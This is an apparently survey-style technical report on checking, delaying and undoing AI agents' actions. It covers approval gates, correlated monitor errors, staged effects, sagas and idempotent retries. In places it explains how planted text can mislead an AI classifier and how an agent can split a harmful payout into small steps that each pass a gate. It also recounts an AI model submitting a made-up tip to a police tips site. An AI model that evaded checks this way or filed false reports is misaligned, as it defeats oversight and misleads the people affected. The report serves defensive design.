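To check the shop's mailing, the reviewer would need to see the finished email, the number of recipients, and the prices in the email and on the official list. A reminder that nobody can recall the email would also help. If the prompt shows only a request to use the mail tool, the reviewer can't check any of the details that could be wrong.

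Showing a person the agent's reasoning is risky because a persuasive explanation might mislead them, just as Anthropic fears it could mislead its classifier. To reduce this risk, the shop could have ordinary software fetch the official price and count the recipients, then show those facts before the agent's explanation.

AWS also recommends a time limit on each approval request. If nobody responds in time, the request goes to another reviewer or the system takes a safe fallback, usually blocking the action. If a task is already half finished, as in the database move, somebody would first have to check that blocking it is safe. Standing approvals can save time on routine work, but AWS advises developers to tie each one to a specific command or resource and make it easy to withdraw.

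### Checking only the severe actions

The evidence on habituation supports asking people to approve very few actions. AWS proposes letting agents read without approval, requiring one reviewer for minor changes, and applying stricter rules to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It also recommends using fixed rules to categorize actions, since planted text could cause an AI model to label a dangerous action as minor.

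A sandbox can also reduce the number of actions that need review. In OpenAI's example, it kept 93% of actions from reaching the reviewer. OpenAI advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox's boundary, for instance by giving the agent access to one more folder, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve everything.

An agent can do serious harm through steps that each look minor. If a shop requires approval only for refunds above $100, an agent can pay out $4,000 without approval by issuing 50 refunds of $80. An attacker can split a task this way deliberately, or a confused agent can do it by accident.

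Hossain and colleagues tested this with 95 sessions that became harmful only through a combination of steps. NEXUS caught none of them when it checked each step separately. When it also kept a record of the sensitive items the agent had encountered, the permissions the agent had accumulated, how often it had tried something unsafe and how much it had spent, NEXUS caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 legitimate sessions. The researchers wrote the sessions to contain exactly these patterns, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well NEXUS would work in real use, but the test does show that checking steps separately can fail completely.

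A gate can take earlier steps into account and still send only a few actions to a person for approval. The shop could allow $80 refunds automatically until the day's total reached $500, then require approval. Similarly, an agent may write a script in its project folder without a check, but when it tries to run the script, Anthropic's classifier examines what the script would do. Cordon addresses the same weakness by holding back several effects and checking them together.

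### Second chances and shared mistakes

A 10% miss rate matters much less in a car's monitor than in a gate, because the monitor has several chances to detect a danger and the gate has only one chance to stop each action. In the earlier example of a car 60 metres from a wall, the monitor had about eight chances. If it missed 10% of the time and each miss were independent, it would miss all eight only once in 100 million approaches. A gate with the same miss rate would let through one in ten irreversible harmful actions.

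The calculation for the car is too optimistic because a monitor's errors usually share a cause. If fog blocks the sensor throughout 1% of approaches, the monitor will miss the wall at least 1% of the time, however many readings it takes. Extra readings help with brief, random errors, which are common in sensors, but not with a lasting fault.

Developers of agents could try to create a second chance by adding another gate. If each gate misses 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they always make the same mistakes, both will miss 10% and the second gate is useless. For miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors, the chance that both miss is

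m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

If two gates each miss 10% of bad actions and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of bad actions get past both, compared with 1% if the misses are independent. The second gate would still add false alarms. If each gate independently blocks 1% of harmless actions, together they block nearly 2%.

Anthropic's study with the paid testers shows how often the testers and the classifier missed the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. That means both caught 137 and both missed 110. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 100. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of the ones it missed, presumably because some dangerous commands are harder for both people and software to recognize.

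Adding these testers as a second check would have reduced the classifier's misses from 116 to 110. Even if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, misses would have fallen only to about 100, because the testers approved nearly everything. A reviewer who examined each command carefully might have caught many more.

Two AI models can make the same mistakes because they have similar training or read the same misleading text. Sah and colleagues used the same model as both agent and checker, so the checker may have overlooked some violations for the same reason that the agent committed them. They suggest pairing a small agent with a larger checker and adding a fixed rule that accepts an identifier only if an earlier tool call returned it.

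Anthropic tries to separate its checks by giving them different information. One model scans web pages and files for planted instructions before the agent reads them. The classifier that judges the agent's actions never receives that material, so planted instructions can't influence it directly. But it can't check whether a job number in a deletion request came from a real search or the agent made it up. OpenAI's reviewer receives the results of the agent's tool calls and can look up missing facts, which helps it catch such errors but exposes it to the same planted text as the agent.

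## Can effects be held back long enough to be checked?

A gate can usually check an irreversible action only once, because the action takes effect as soon as the gate allows it. Software can allow more time for checking by preparing the effect and keeping it where nobody outside can see it. A car's recovery margin comes from physics, but an agent's developers have to build one and decide how long it should last. Designers of computer systems worked out the basic rule for holding effects back decades ago, when they were mainly worried about crashes.

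### The output commit problem

A long-running program can protect itself against crashes by saving checkpoints and restarting from the latest one. If several programs work together, restarting one may force others back too. Suppose program A returns to a point before it sent a message to program B. B then has to return to a point before it received the message, because otherwise its state would reflect a message that A hasn't sent. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes a domino effect in which one restart forces another until the programs have lost all their work. Even then, every program involved can go back.

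Elnozahy and colleagues represent the outside world as an extra process that never fails, takes no part in recovery and cannot roll back. For example, a printer can't undo printing a character. Before the system sends output to this process, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. They call this the output commit problem.

Suppose a cash machine pays out $100 and the bank's computer crashes before it has saved the withdrawal. The computer restarts from a checkpoint in which the $100 is still in the account, even though the customer has the cash. The bank can avoid this if, before the machine pays out, it writes the withdrawal to storage that survives crashes. This adds a short wait, which Elnozahy and colleagues measure as the time between the program issuing an output and the system releasing it. Saving a full checkpoint before every payment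 would make the wait longer, so systems that deal with the outside world often log each event instead and replay the log after a crash.

This rule protects against lost records but not bad decisions. The shop's computer could safely record the wrong price and then send it to 4,000 customers without breaking the rule. For agents, developers keep the wait but release an effect only after it has passed a check. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026), for instance, proposes making an agent's effects visible only after validation has succeeded.

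### Copies and trial runs

Changes to files are the easiest effects to hold back. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that stores an agent's changes in a separate layer on top of the real files. The agent works as usual, and the user reviews the changes at the end of the session, then commits or discards them. After each command, the software shows the agent what has changed so the agent can restore an earlier state itself.

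A trial run, such as one in Tether's disposable copies, lets a checker see what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that cleans up a software project and rebuilds it. In one project it deletes temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. A gate that reads only the command can't distinguish these cases, because a separate file in each project defines what "clean" means.

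Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command there with the network switched off. It then lists the consequences that might matter, such as changed files, attempted connections and reads of stored passwords. An AI model compares this list with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result, so the command doesn't have to run twice. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

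Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| What the AI judge saw besides the conversation | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Effects predicted by an AI model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
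| Effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented at least as much harm as observing them in a trial run, but it left the judge so uncertain that the judge still blocked most of the harmless twins. The trial run's main benefit was therefore fewer false alarms, which matter a great deal when most commands are harmless.

The same researchers tested YoloFS, where the agent had to notice and undo the damage itself. The agent restored an earlier state in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and the damage remained in 33 of the other 36. On a second collection of 682 tasks, 21.2% ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% with no safeguard. That difference could easily be chance, but Wu and colleagues point to a real weakness. A staged copy of the files cannot recall a password the agent has already sent over the network.

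Trial runs can also miss harmful effects. A malicious tool might detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful there, or delay the harm until a later command. A trial run that never contacts a remote service can't show how that service would respond. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that tests each repair to a live online service on a small replica first. The replica replays the last five minutes of measurements from the real service, and the system simulates how the effects would spread to connected services over the next 60 seconds. A repair that slowly fills a disk and causes a failure an hour later would probably pass.

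### Queues, timers and small first batches

The effects of sending an email to customers cannot be undone, but software can write the full message and hold it in a queue before sending it. A timed delay sends the email after a set period unless something cancels it, while an approval queue holds it until something approves it. If nobody responds, the email goes out under a timed delay but stays unsent in an approval queue.

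Gmail's "undo send" delays each email by 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings. *Build the Undo First* (Safahi, 2026) mentions delays like this, along with trash folders that keep deleted files for a month, as reasons people expect to be able to take back their mistakes. But a queued email hasn't been sent, so cancelling it leaves nothing to repair, whereas moving a file to the trash delays only its final erasure. The file has already disappeared from its folder, and a program that needs it may fail at once.

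Banks use much longer delays. Since October 2024, British law has allowed a bank to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours beyond the normal deadline if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives the bank time to contact the customer. Customers would not tolerate a longer delay on every payment, so the bank first needs a quick check to decide which ones to hold.

The shop could also send its email to a few customers first and wait for complaints. Software companies do something similar, called a canary release, with new versions of their products. Like a spending cap, this limits exposure after commit, but any mistake still affects the first recipients.

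The first batch has to be large enough for somebody to report the problem. If each recipient has an independent chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose 2% of customers would write to the shop about a wrong price. A first batch of 40 emails would produce at least one complaint only 55% of the time, but a batch of 200 would do so 98% of the time. The shop also has to wait for people to read the email, which may take a day. Sending a small first batch wouldn't help with the law firm's confidential file, because even one email would do the harm.

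Small first releases may become more important for software as people review fewer changes beforehand, because the first users of an unreviewed change may be the first people able to notice a fault. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that coding agents triggered more than half of the roughly six million daily deployments on the hosting service Vercel by June 2026, up from less than 3% six months earlier. Many of these were previews that the public never saw. The article also cites data from 22,000 developers, in which the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

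### How long is long enough?

A timed delay before commit is useful only if

hold time > time to detect a problem + time to decide + time to cancel

The same condition applied to the car 60 metres from a wall, where the 0.3-second delay had to fit within a 1.17-second margin. The shop, however, can choose its hold time.

Suppose the shop holds each email for 30 seconds. Caper's AI judge decided within 3.2 seconds in half of cases and within 6.4 seconds in 95% of them. It was judging shell commands, but a checker for emails might take about as long. If detecting the problem takes 6.4 seconds, and the software needs another second to decide and delete the email, more than 22 seconds remain, enough for a second model to check the email.

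Now suppose the checker is an employee who gets an alert on a phone. If the employee takes two minutes to open the alert, 30 seconds to read the email and find the wrong price, ten seconds to decide and five to press cancel, the total is 165 seconds. By then the email has been gone for more than two minutes. An employee already at the screen would also be too late, because reading alone takes up the whole 30-second delay.

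The shop could hold the email for five minutes instead, but that would fail whenever the employee was at lunch. For a message that can wait until the next morning, an approval queue is safer because someone has to look at each email before it goes out. The shop would still have to keep the number of approvals small, because people quickly get used to pressing "yes".

If the shop held every email for 6.4 seconds, about one in 20 would leave before the automatic checker had finished. It would be better to release each email when its check succeeds than after a fixed time. Most emails would then leave after three or four seconds, slow checks would have time to finish, and emails would stay in the queue if the checker crashed.

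A long hold also gives the facts more time to change, as in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues on database writes. At the moment of release, the software should therefore repeat any check that depends on facts that may have changed.

Detection can take far longer than any practical hold if nobody is looking. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a site that collects public tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a made-up tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. Holding the form for 30 seconds, or even a week, would have helped only if a person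 or program had examined it during that time.

### A secret that passes through four steps

A checker that reviews several held effects together can find harm that no single step reveals. Chen and colleagues built their system, Cordon, around this idea. It keeps file changes in a shadow copy and outgoing messages in an outbox. In their example, an agent is investigating an outage, and the logs contain an API key, a secret that programs use like a password.

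| Step | Judged alone | What Cordon records |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Necessary for the diagnosis | This result contains a secret |
| Summarize the failures | Routine | The summary depends on the logs |
| Write a note about the repair | Routine | A new file, in the shadow copy only |
| Tell colleagues on Slack | Expected | The message depends on the summary and is waiting in the outbox |

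Cordon gives every result an identifier and records which later steps use it. At the end of the task, it can follow a path from the logs to the summary to the message. If the Slack channel isn't permitted to receive the secret, Cordon cancels the message and discards the note. A gate that checked each call separately could reasonably allow all four calls. A filter that searched the final message for the key might also miss it, because the agent may have encoded or rephrased what it read.

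The agent can work normally in the meantime. When it reads a file it has changed, it sees its own version from the shadow copy, while everyone else still sees the original. Each outbox entry records the message, its destination, the results it depends on and whether the agent has permission to send it. The entry also has a unique key, so that a crash during release doesn't cause Cordon to send the message twice.

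When the agent finishes, Cordon validates the files, messages, permissions and dependencies as one unit. It then either moves the approved files into the real workspace and releases the messages, or discards everything. It can also hold a message until a person approves it. The approval covers only that message and its destination, and expires after a limited time.

Staging also reveals harm that comes from the number of effects. In one test, an agent ran a clean-up command in a folder where it had permission to delete files, so a sandbox would have allowed the command. Cordon first collected the deletions in the shadow copy, then discarded them before they affected any real files because there were more than its policy permitted.

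Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, including software development, customer support and office work. Without a safeguard, the agent committed a harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 before commit, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

The perfect score warrants some caution. The researchers built the workflows themselves by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. They defined violations using the same list of rules that Cordon enforces, so the test shows that Cordon enforces those rules well, but not which harms the rules leave out. Even for new workflows of the same kind, 45 successes out of 45 are compatible with a miss rate of about 6%.

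The score of 14 is also hard to interpret. Each kind of defence faced only its own five workflows, so the score doesn't measure any single product or all nine defences working together. A company that combined an output filter, a sandbox and a gate on tool calls might have stopped more. The researchers also wrote the adapted versions of the defences, which the original developers might have set up differently.

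All 45 workflows were risky, so a system that blocked everything would have scored just as well. The agent also did harmless tasks from two standard tests. It scored 87.5% on simulated customer service without Cordon and 90.0% with it, and 100% on command-line tasks both times. This is evidence that Cordon doesn't block everything, but the harmless tasks may rarely involve secrets. Cordon treats a summary of a log containing a key as sensitive even if the summary leaves out the key, so it would probably also stop some harmless status reports.

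Staging added a moderate delay when the tester approved every flagged action. A risky workflow then took 31.4 seconds on average, including the wait for approval, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon. When the tester rejected the flagged actions, it took 23.6 seconds, partly because the agent stopped earlier. Discarding the staged changes after a failed step typically took four milliseconds. Cordon typically left no differences, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. A standard Git command for restoring files typically left 73 differences, because Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking, and the task could continue in none of the trials.

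Cordon can't hold back effects it can't observe. If a plug-in sends messages through its own connection, they never enter the outbox. Cordon either blocks tools that can't describe their effects or records that they crossed its boundary.

### When an effect may leave the queue

Checking a whole task requires knowing when the task is complete and whether anything else could still interfere with it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) separates these two questions. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails the traveller a confirmation. If the email goes out and the flight booking then fails, the traveller has a confirmation for a trip that doesn't exist.

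Atomix makes the three bookings immediately because they can be cancelled, though the hotel may charge a fee. It holds the email and reports it to the agent as "queued". Once the agent has finished its calls, Atomix seals the group so nothing more can join it. If a booking has failed, Atomix cancels the others and deletes the email.

Sealing isn't enough when several agents work on the same booking. One agent may be moving the trip to Tuesday while another prepares an email that gives the date as Monday. Atomix therefore numbers the groups in order. For each resource r, such as the booking, it keeps a marker, frontier(r), which reaches a number e only when every group with a lower number that touches r has finished or failed. A group with number e may release its effects when

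frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it has read or changed

If the change to Tuesday is group 7 and the email is group 8, the email has to wait until group 7 finishes. Atomix then detects that the date has changed since the second agent read it, so it abandons group 8 and the second agent has to start again with the new date. Four simulated agents making conflicting changes to the same orders caused about five conflicts per run without this kind of protection, and none in 100 runs with Atomix. Agents working on different orders didn't have to wait for each other.

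The researchers also created 500 situations in which an email should not go out, for example because another step had failed or timed out.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Send at once, compensate after a failure | 400 |
| Restart from a checkpoint after a failure | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly listed as reversible | 300 |

Atomix still delivered all 500 valid emails. Two older methods also sent no invalid ones, but they required more programming for each tool. The last row shows that Atomix's result depends heavily on how the developer classifies emails. If the developer classifies them as reversible, Atomix sends them immediately instead of holding them.

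Atomix doesn't check the content of emails. The shop's wrong price would pass, because every step succeeded. To catch such an error, developers have to supply their own check, which runs after Atomix has sealed the group and before it releases anything.

Release can also go wrong when a group contains several irreversible effects. Suppose the shop wants to pay a supplier and email the supplier a confirmation. If the payment goes through but the mail server rejects the email, only half of the group has committed. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the two services can prevent this unless both services support a joint commit, which ordinary mail servers don't. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went through.

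The order of release matters too. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) examines systems where an agent issues two effects in one order and the software releases them in another. If the shop's correction arrives before the email with the wrong price, customers may believe the wrong price, and nobody can change the order of the messages afterwards.

### What waiting cannot do

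An agent sometimes needs the real reply before it can continue. A "queued" notice is enough if sending an email is the last step of a task, but not if the next step depends on the customer's answer. Atomix avoids part of the problem by making cancellable bookings immediately, so the agent gets real confirmation numbers. It delays only irreversible steps. Developers can often arrange a task so that these steps come last.

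Another option is to let the agent continue with a guess while it waits for a reply. *AOSpec* (2026) describes a system in which agents save time by working from provisional replies, with sandboxes that can reverse their changes to files and programs. The system excludes any effect it can't isolate. An agent can therefore use a provisional reply to continue its own analysis, but not to find out what a customer will decide.

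Even short delays add up in a conversation. If a support agent sends ten replies and the software holds each for 30 seconds, the customer waits an extra five minutes and may well leave. A three-second automatic check on each reply would add only half a minute. When the software holds an order to buy shares for ten minutes, a price change could make a sensible order a bad one, so the software would also need a price limit. In the earlier database move, the warehouse misses another 30 orders for every hour that the last change waits for approval.

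Choosing how much work to hold together also involves a trade-off. Cordon validates a whole task, so it can connect a message with a log that the agent read much earlier. But if an agent works for a day, its colleagues may wait a day for its first message, and one bad step could lead Cordon to discard everything. Mohammadi and colleagues prefer the smallest group of effects that must succeed or fail together, usually one phase of a task. Smaller groups are released sooner, but a leak that begins in one group and ends in another is harder to detect unless the software records where the secret went.

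Finally, a delay helps only if someone or something checks the action before the delay ends. If the shop holds its mailings for ten minutes but assigns no person or program to read them, 4,000 customers will still receive the wrong price.

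## Can effects be repaired after release?

A check before release sometimes passes a bad action, and a good action can become unwanted when a later step of the same task fails. If a shop's agent reserves stock for an order and the customer's bank then refuses the payment, somebody has to cancel the reservation. Database researchers developed a method for such cases in the 1980s, and several systems for AI agents now use it.

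### Steps that come with their own undo

A database usually protects a task by locking the records it uses until the task is complete. That works well for tasks that last milliseconds, but if a task takes hours, everyone else who needs those records has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long task into steps that each commit at once. Every step T has a compensating step C, and the system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

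T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Either the whole task succeeds, or it stops after step j and the system runs the compensations in reverse order, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that booked a flight and then paid for an extra bag may need the booking to still exist when it requests a refund for the bag.

A compensation reverses a step's own effect, which isn't the same as restoring the old data. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations, a saga adds one, and other customers then add five. Resetting the count to 80 would erase the other customers' five reservations, so the compensation subtracts one from 86. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* adds that compensation guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the state that would exist if the step had never run. For example, someone may have found the flight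 full in the meantime and flown with another airline.

For some tasks, a system can recover from a failure by finishing the work instead of undoing it. It saves its progress and retries the unfinished steps until they succeed. This needs no compensations, but it works only if every step eventually succeeds when retried. It suits paying interest on a bank's accounts, but not booking a seat on a full flight.

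Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledged that if a compensation has a bug, the system can neither finish the task nor undo it, and a programmer may have to fix the code by hand. They also noted that some steps, such as firing a missile, have no compensation at all. For a posted letter, they suggested sending a second letter that explains the problem.

### Unwinding a trip

Suppose an agent books a trip in four steps, and the last one fails because no car is available.

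| Step | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight for $400 | Cancel within 24 hours for a full refund | A payment and a refund on the card statement |
| Book a hotel for $300 | Cancel for a $50 fee | A loss of $50 |
| Email the traveller a confirmation | Send a correction | The traveller may have acted on the first email |
| Hire a car | None needed, because the step failed | Nothing |

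The agent undoes its actions in reverse order, sending the correction, then cancelling the hotel and the flight. The traveller has lost $50 and has two contradictory emails. If the traveller has already arranged a meeting at the destination, the correction doesn't cancel it.

Strict reverse order is also awkward here because the correction goes out before the agent knows whether it can cancel anything. If the hotel refuses, the correction is wrong too. *A Compensating Transaction Example in Twelve Notations*, which also discusses a travel agency, points out that a compensation need not be the exact reverse of an activity. Here it would be better to cancel both bookings first and then write to the traveller once.

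Better still, the agent could send the confirmation email last, as Atomix does by holding it back. arc42's *saga pattern* recommends making an irreversible step the pivot, the point after which the task only goes forward, or placing it after the pivot, where software can retry it until it succeeds. If the email comes after the car, the failure costs $50 and nobody receives a false confirmation.

### Sagas for AI agents

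A traditional saga follows a script that a programmer wrote in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes and can lose track of them. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes agents that cancel a flight but leave the hotel booked because the earlier booking has dropped out of the model's attention. Its system keeps a record outside the model of every operation, its compensation and the operations that depend on it. After a failure, the software follows these dependencies to work out what to undo. Because models are poor at finding their own errors, separate model instances with short contexts check the important steps.

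SagaLLM is supposed to end a failed task with a "coherently compensated return to the original state", but a saga cannot guarantee this, as the traveller's lost $50 shows.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that detect, diagnose and repair failures in cloud services. When a repair doesn't work, the system undoes it before trying another, so that failed attempts don't pile up and make the service worse. STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents on two sets of test problems, and the ability to undo and retry was an important reason. Software can often restore an old cloud setting, but it can't recover the customers who left while a bad one was live. A survey, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), finds that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

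*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) describes software that handles rollback instead of leaving it to the agent's reasoning. The software logs every tool call. When a call fails, it retries if the fault looks temporary, then uses a model to find an alternative tool. If that fails too, it runs a compensating action for every completed call in the log, starting with the latest. The agent then receives a summary and continues.

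The researchers tested RAC on failures that the task description didn't mention. In one task, an agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must cancel the other two. RAC left no bookings in place in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and an ordinary agent in none. When the researchers replaced the small model behind these systems with GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it.

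A repair system can also do harm. When researchers removed SagaLLM's limits in a scheduling task with permanently broken machines, it kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. On a real booking site, each of those might have incurred a fee.

### When a missing undo counts as no effect

RAC needs a list of which tool reverses which. Developers can supply the pairs, or tool suppliers can add them to a tool's description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to find them. If RAC finds no tool that reverses a given tool, it treats that tool as having no side effects.

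This default is dangerous. A tool can lack a compensation because there is nothing to undo, as with a flight search, or because its effect can't be undone, as with a sent email. The assumption is therefore most likely to be wrong for irreversible tools. In the trip above, RAC would cancel the hotel and the flight, but if it found no compensation for the email, it would treat the email as harmless and leave the traveller still expecting to fly.

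Perera and colleagues acknowledge the problem but justify their choice by pointing out that no tool can "unprint" a page, and that an error every time an agent printed something would obstruct ordinary work. They leave other solutions, such as letting the user decide, to future research. A developer could instead treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive, as the Model Context Protocol does, and avoid most of the obstruction by marking each tool as harmless, compensable or final. A rollback that reached a final step would stop and show a person what it couldn't undo, and a gate would use the same label to check the step before it ran.

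Rollback also needs a trigger. RAC starts it when a tool reports an error or a user-written check detects one. Neither would happen with the shop's email that gave the wrong price.

### Rewinding an agent's workspace

Within a sandbox, software can restore an earlier state directly, without a compensation for every step. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. The checkpoint covers the files in the agent's workspace and the agent's context, which is the text of the conversation and tool results the model works from. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The software then restores the files and context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

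AgentRewind can't undo network requests or changes at outside services, and it doesn't restore running programs, although another system, DeltaBox, can. If the agent sent an email after the checkpoint, rewinding removes the record of it from the agent's context but doesn't unsend the email. Unless the note mentions the email, the agent may well send it again.

The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The researchers also continued each of 50 stuck runs with and without rewinding. The agent recovered in 30% of them with it and 8% without it.

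The gain depends on restoring files and context together. When the software rewound the context but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, worse than never rewinding. The agent then worked from a memory that no longer matched its files. Leaving out the note reduced the success rate to 51.2%, since the agent had no record of which approach had failed.

Zhuang and colleagues also compared rewinding with a safety model that reviewed every action before it ran. With GPT-5.4, the review did markedly worse than no review, and with a smaller model it made little difference. For work inside a sandbox, good repair can therefore be more useful than strict checking. But the test measured completed tasks, not harm, and many of the tasks involve operations that destroy files, which favours a system that can restore them. On a standard set of command-line tasks, the gain was much smaller, from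 78.7% to 83.1%.

### When the reply gets lost

An agent often has to decide whether to repeat an action without knowing whether it worked. Suppose it tries to charge a customer $1,200 for a subscription and the connection times out. If the request never arrived, the agent should try again, but if the payment went through and only the reply was lost, a second attempt charges the customer twice.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, argues that a more intelligent model can't solve this by reasoning. Both situations look identical to the agent but require opposite actions, so any fixed choice is wrong in one of them. The tool must either let the agent look up what happened or make a second attempt harmless. Tools usually do the latter with an idempotency key, a unique label attached to the request. If the server has already handled a request with that key, it doesn't carry out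 the action again. In tests with three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, tools that supported safe retries reduced the rate of duplicate effects by 57 percentage points.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) measured the effect of checking first. Their agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message, using simulated tools that sometimes timed out or returned outdated information.

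| Fault level | Runs with duplicate effects, blind retry | Runs with duplicate effects, check before retry |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% |

Each figure comes from 25 runs, and the researchers had instructed the blind agent to retry without checking, so the table doesn't show how often agents would choose to do that. Some duplicates may remain even with checking, because an agent that checks before a sent message appears in the records will send another. arc42 warns that the same delay can interfere with a rollback, when a charge that seemed to have failed goes through after its refund.

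In a separate test, an agent that checked and then never retried did about as well as one that retried when the check found nothing. It completed about 80% of tasks, compared with 72% for the agent that retried, and caused slightly fewer duplicates.

### Doing a task and recovering from a fault

An agent that fails after a fault may simply have been unable to do the task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separate the two by running every task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. They then calculate the recovery rate only from the cases in which the normal run succeeded:

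recovery rate = runs that succeed both normally and with the fault / runs that succeed normally

The main study used 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription, transferring money and changing a database. In the trials with a fault, the server made the change but its reply was lost. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but their recovery rate was only 46.7%. The gap was wider for newer models. With plain retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of normal runs and recovered in 21%, while GLM-5.2 completed 77% and recovered in 22%. Gemini produced duplicate effects in 66% of the trials with a fault.

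These numbers are weaker evidence about the models' judgement than they seem. In the plain-retry version, the software automatically repeated a failed call up to three times. The sample of workflows is also small, so Gemini's true recovery rate on similar work could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 44%.

The success of recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. On four of the workflows, the researchers tested the newer models with faults at three different times.

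| When the fault struck | Recovery with plain retry | With idempotency keys | With a check before retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 46% | 75% |

Faults partway through were the hardest to repair because they left something half made. In the Git workflow, for instance, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt. A fourth method, which kept a log on the agent's side but couldn't inspect the server, also failed in all of these cases. Checking first helped with only one workflow, a cloud deployment in which the agent could see that the new service already existed and direct traffic to it. In the other three, the agent either couldn't see the half-finished work or had no tool to clean it up.

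Keys did little in the main study because only three of the 12 services recognized them. When the researchers added support to every service, the newer models' recovery rate after a lost reply rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates. The models had not changed, so most of their apparent lack of skill was due to the services. However, Sah and colleagues derive each key from the content of the call, so if a customer wants two identical orders within one task, the server drops the second.

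UndoBench tests faults in the connection and the servers, not mistakes by the agent, so it can't show how often an agent would successfully undo its own bad decision. That may be harder, since the agent first has to realize the decision was bad. UndoBench also leaves out sagas and checkpoints, partly because nobody can take a snapshot of an outside payment service.

### Repair compared with a vehicle's backup

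Unlike an automatic brake, which acts before the crash, a compensation runs after the customer has paid or the reader has opened the email. Engineers can prove that the brake works from every state in which it is needed, but developers usually test a compensation from only a few states, if at all. Such tests miss states like the half-finished changes in UndoBench.

An agent's repair also lacks the independence of a vehicle's backup, because it often comes from the same language model that erred, or a similar one. By default, RAC uses a model to find the compensations, and in AgentRewind the agent decides when and how far to rewind. A model that erred because it misunderstood what a tool does may misunderstand it again during the repair.

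Developers can narrow the gap by preparing the repair in advance, as with the fallback for the database move. In the original saga design, a program has to name the compensation for each step when that step ends, so the system always has a repair on record. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends writing compensations that are safe to rerun if they fail halfway. Developers can also rehearse them, for example by booking and cancelling a refundable room each month to confirm that the cancellation tool still works.

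### When repair justifies a lighter check

Repair lowers the expected loss from a bad action, so it can make an expensive check unnecessary. Let s be the chance that somebody notices the mistake in time and the repair works, R the cost of a successful repair, including any harm done before it, and H the loss if the repair fails. Then

expected loss = sR + (1 − s)H

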